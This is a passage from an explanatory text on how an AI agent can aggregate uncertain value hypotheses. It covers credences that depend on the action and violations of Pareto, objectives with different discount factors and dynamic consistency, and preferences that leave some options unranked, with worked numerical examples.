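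Facts can also affect the credences. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Its duty-based rule favours the patient, while its utilitarian calculation favours the insulin, but only because the robot, short of time and computing power, wrongly predicts that the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil propose lowering the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates the left room, where its prediction is unreliable, and leaving it unchanged for the right room.

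When credences depend on the action, the combined ranking can contradict a preference that all the theories share. Suppose, in a variant of the example, that both theories favour the left room. Utilitarianism gives left 10 and right 8, the duty-based theory gives left 2 and right 1, and each starts with credence 0.5. If utilitarianism's credence falls to 0.05 for the left room, left gets 0.05 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, or about 2.7 if the credences are rescaled to add up to 1. Right gets 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, so the robot goes right even though both theories favour left. Szabo and Modgil show that a broad class of rules, including the maximization of expected choiceworthiness, violates weak Pareto in this way.

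Szabo and Modgil regard the violation as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose one hospital cures 90 per cent of mild cases and 30 per cent of severe ones, and another cures 80 and 20 per cent. If nine tenths of the first hospital's patients are severe cases and nine tenths of the second's are mild, the first cures 36 per cent overall and the second 74. They conclude that the violation need not be a fault, and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

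The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. A patient choosing between the hospitals should go to the first, because the choice doesn't change how severe the illness is. Similarly, whether utilitarianism is correct doesn't depend on which door the robot considers. The doubt is about the estimate of the insulin's value. If the insulin would save 24 people in a lasting blockade, and a cautious robot gives such a blockade a probability of only 0.1, the insulin's expected value is 2.4 lives. The robot can make that correction in its world model, keep the same credences for both rooms and never go against a unanimous verdict.

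### Objectives that discount the future differently

Hypotheses can agree on every probability and still discount future rewards differently. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor of 0.9 means that a reward counts for 0.9 as much with each step of delay. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that must either work or play each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, since people care mostly about today's fun. Work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values with equal weights.

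| Plan | Value as play | Value as work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent recalculates every day, it gets the same table each time and ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

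Pitis proves that this is a general problem. He combines the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference with dynamic consistency, the requirement that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match the preferences it will have tomorrow. If the objectives may have different discount factors, no single reward that depends only on the current state and action satisfies all these conditions unless it ignores an objective.

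If two plans are equally good as play and differ only as work, the combined agent's preference between them must fade with delay at the rate for work, 0.9. If they differ only as play, the preference must fade at 0.5. One agent can't have both rates for the same step, just as it couldn't have both probabilities for rain.

The solution is for the agent to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at each step. After one day the weights are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play, so the weight on work has grown by a factor of 1.8 relative to the weight on play. After five days the factor is 1.8⁵, or about 19. On the second day, working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan and works.

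This doesn't contradict Harsanyi's theorem, because the weights are equal and fixed when whole plans are valued from the first day. They change only when the agent expresses the same sum from a later day's point of view. However, the combined reward now depends on the past, which is a further limit on single reward functions beyond those Skalse and Abate found. Pitis shows that the agent needs to store only one extra number per objective, its accumulated discounting, rather than the entire past, which would be impractical.

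Even with no new evidence, an agent that weights its value hypotheses by credence will drift towards the most patient one. If one hypothesis has credence 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.95, and another has credence 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.99, the second has more weight after ten steps, and its relative weight keeps growing. The initial weights therefore determine all the later ones, and Pitis thinks it wrong for later generations to be stuck with their ancestors' preferences.

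He proposes two compromises. The agent can reset its weights every so many steps, or it can use "historical discounting", which blends the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step so that old preferences gradually count for less. In one of his calculations, people's taste moves over ten steps from daily play to play every tenth day. An agent that commits forever plays once and then works, for a value of 3.20 by the first day's standard. One that keeps 90 per cent of its inherited weights at each step plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth day, for about 3.11. One that inherits nothing plays for five days first and gets about 2.64. Keeping 90 per cent of the weights therefore lowers the value to the first generation by about 3 per cent, but lets the agent adapt to later generations' preferences.

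Designers could also avoid the conflict by applying one discount factor to every hypothesis, as they apply one world model. Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct factor to apply. Part of a discount factor can be factual, such as the chance that a project ends before its benefits arrive, and the agent can estimate this part once for all its hypotheses. But the view that later benefits matter less simply because they are later is a value judgement, so replacing it changes the hypothesis.

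### Hypotheses that leave options unranked

Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two lotteries, is the remaining premise that value hypotheses may easily fail. A hypothesis that wild places matter may not settle whether a forest matters more than a reef. We can represent such a hypothesis with a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The hypothesis then ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if every function in the set does.

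*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) shows that much of Harsanyi's result still holds when preferences leave some options unranked. The paper assumes semistrong Pareto, which means that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every party does. It also makes a technical assumption, which holds whenever the parties minimally agree. Under these assumptions, the agent's preferences, like each party's, are represented by a set of utility functions, each a weighted sum of one function from each party's set.

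Suppose hypothesis 2 gives a saved forest the utility λ and a saved reef 1 − λ, where λ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. With credence 0.6 in hypothesis 1 and 0.4 in hypothesis 2, saving the forest scores 0.4λ, which rises from 0.12 to 0.28 as λ increases, while the score for saving the reef falls from 0.28 to 0.12. A pain programme with utility 0.6 under hypothesis 1 scores 0.36, so the agent prefers it to both. A pain programme with utility 0.3 scores 0.18, which lies within both ranges, so the agent can't rank it against either.

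Assuming only Pareto indifference gives a much weaker result. Parties that leave many options unranked are seldom exactly indifferent, so the condition rarely applies, and the agent may add one of a party's utility functions and subtract another. A party's weight can also differ between its utility functions. Danan and colleagues give a case in which the agent weights a party by ¼ when using one of its functions and by ¾ when using another.

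The stronger condition still lets the agent be more decisive than the parties. Suppose two hypotheses both allow any λ between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent may fix λ at 0.7 and judge the forest better, although neither hypothesis supports that judgment. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, rule this out with the same condition they had applied to beliefs: if no party finds one lottery at least as good as another, neither does the agent. Then every combination of the parties' utility functions must appear in some weighted sum in the agent's set, though the weights may vary between combinations and some may be zero. When all the parties have the same set of utility functions, the two conditions together require the agent to have exactly that set.

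Whether an agent should preserve such gaps depends on where they come from. Danan and colleagues mention that people may be undecided, or that their preferences may be complete but hard for an observer to identify. An AI that learns values from limited data will often face the second case. It can then treat each value of λ as a separate hypothesis with its own credence, which restores a complete ranking. But if the forest and the reef really have no common measure, averaging over λ adds a comparison that doesn't exist under the original hypothesis.

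An agent that leaves some options unranked can be led into a loss. It may swap the forest for the reef, since it ranks neither above the other. It may then swap the reef for nine tenths of the forest, since it can't rank those two either. It now has less forest than it started with, which is worse under every utility function in its set. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, but then what it should do depends on its past choices as well as on what is now available.
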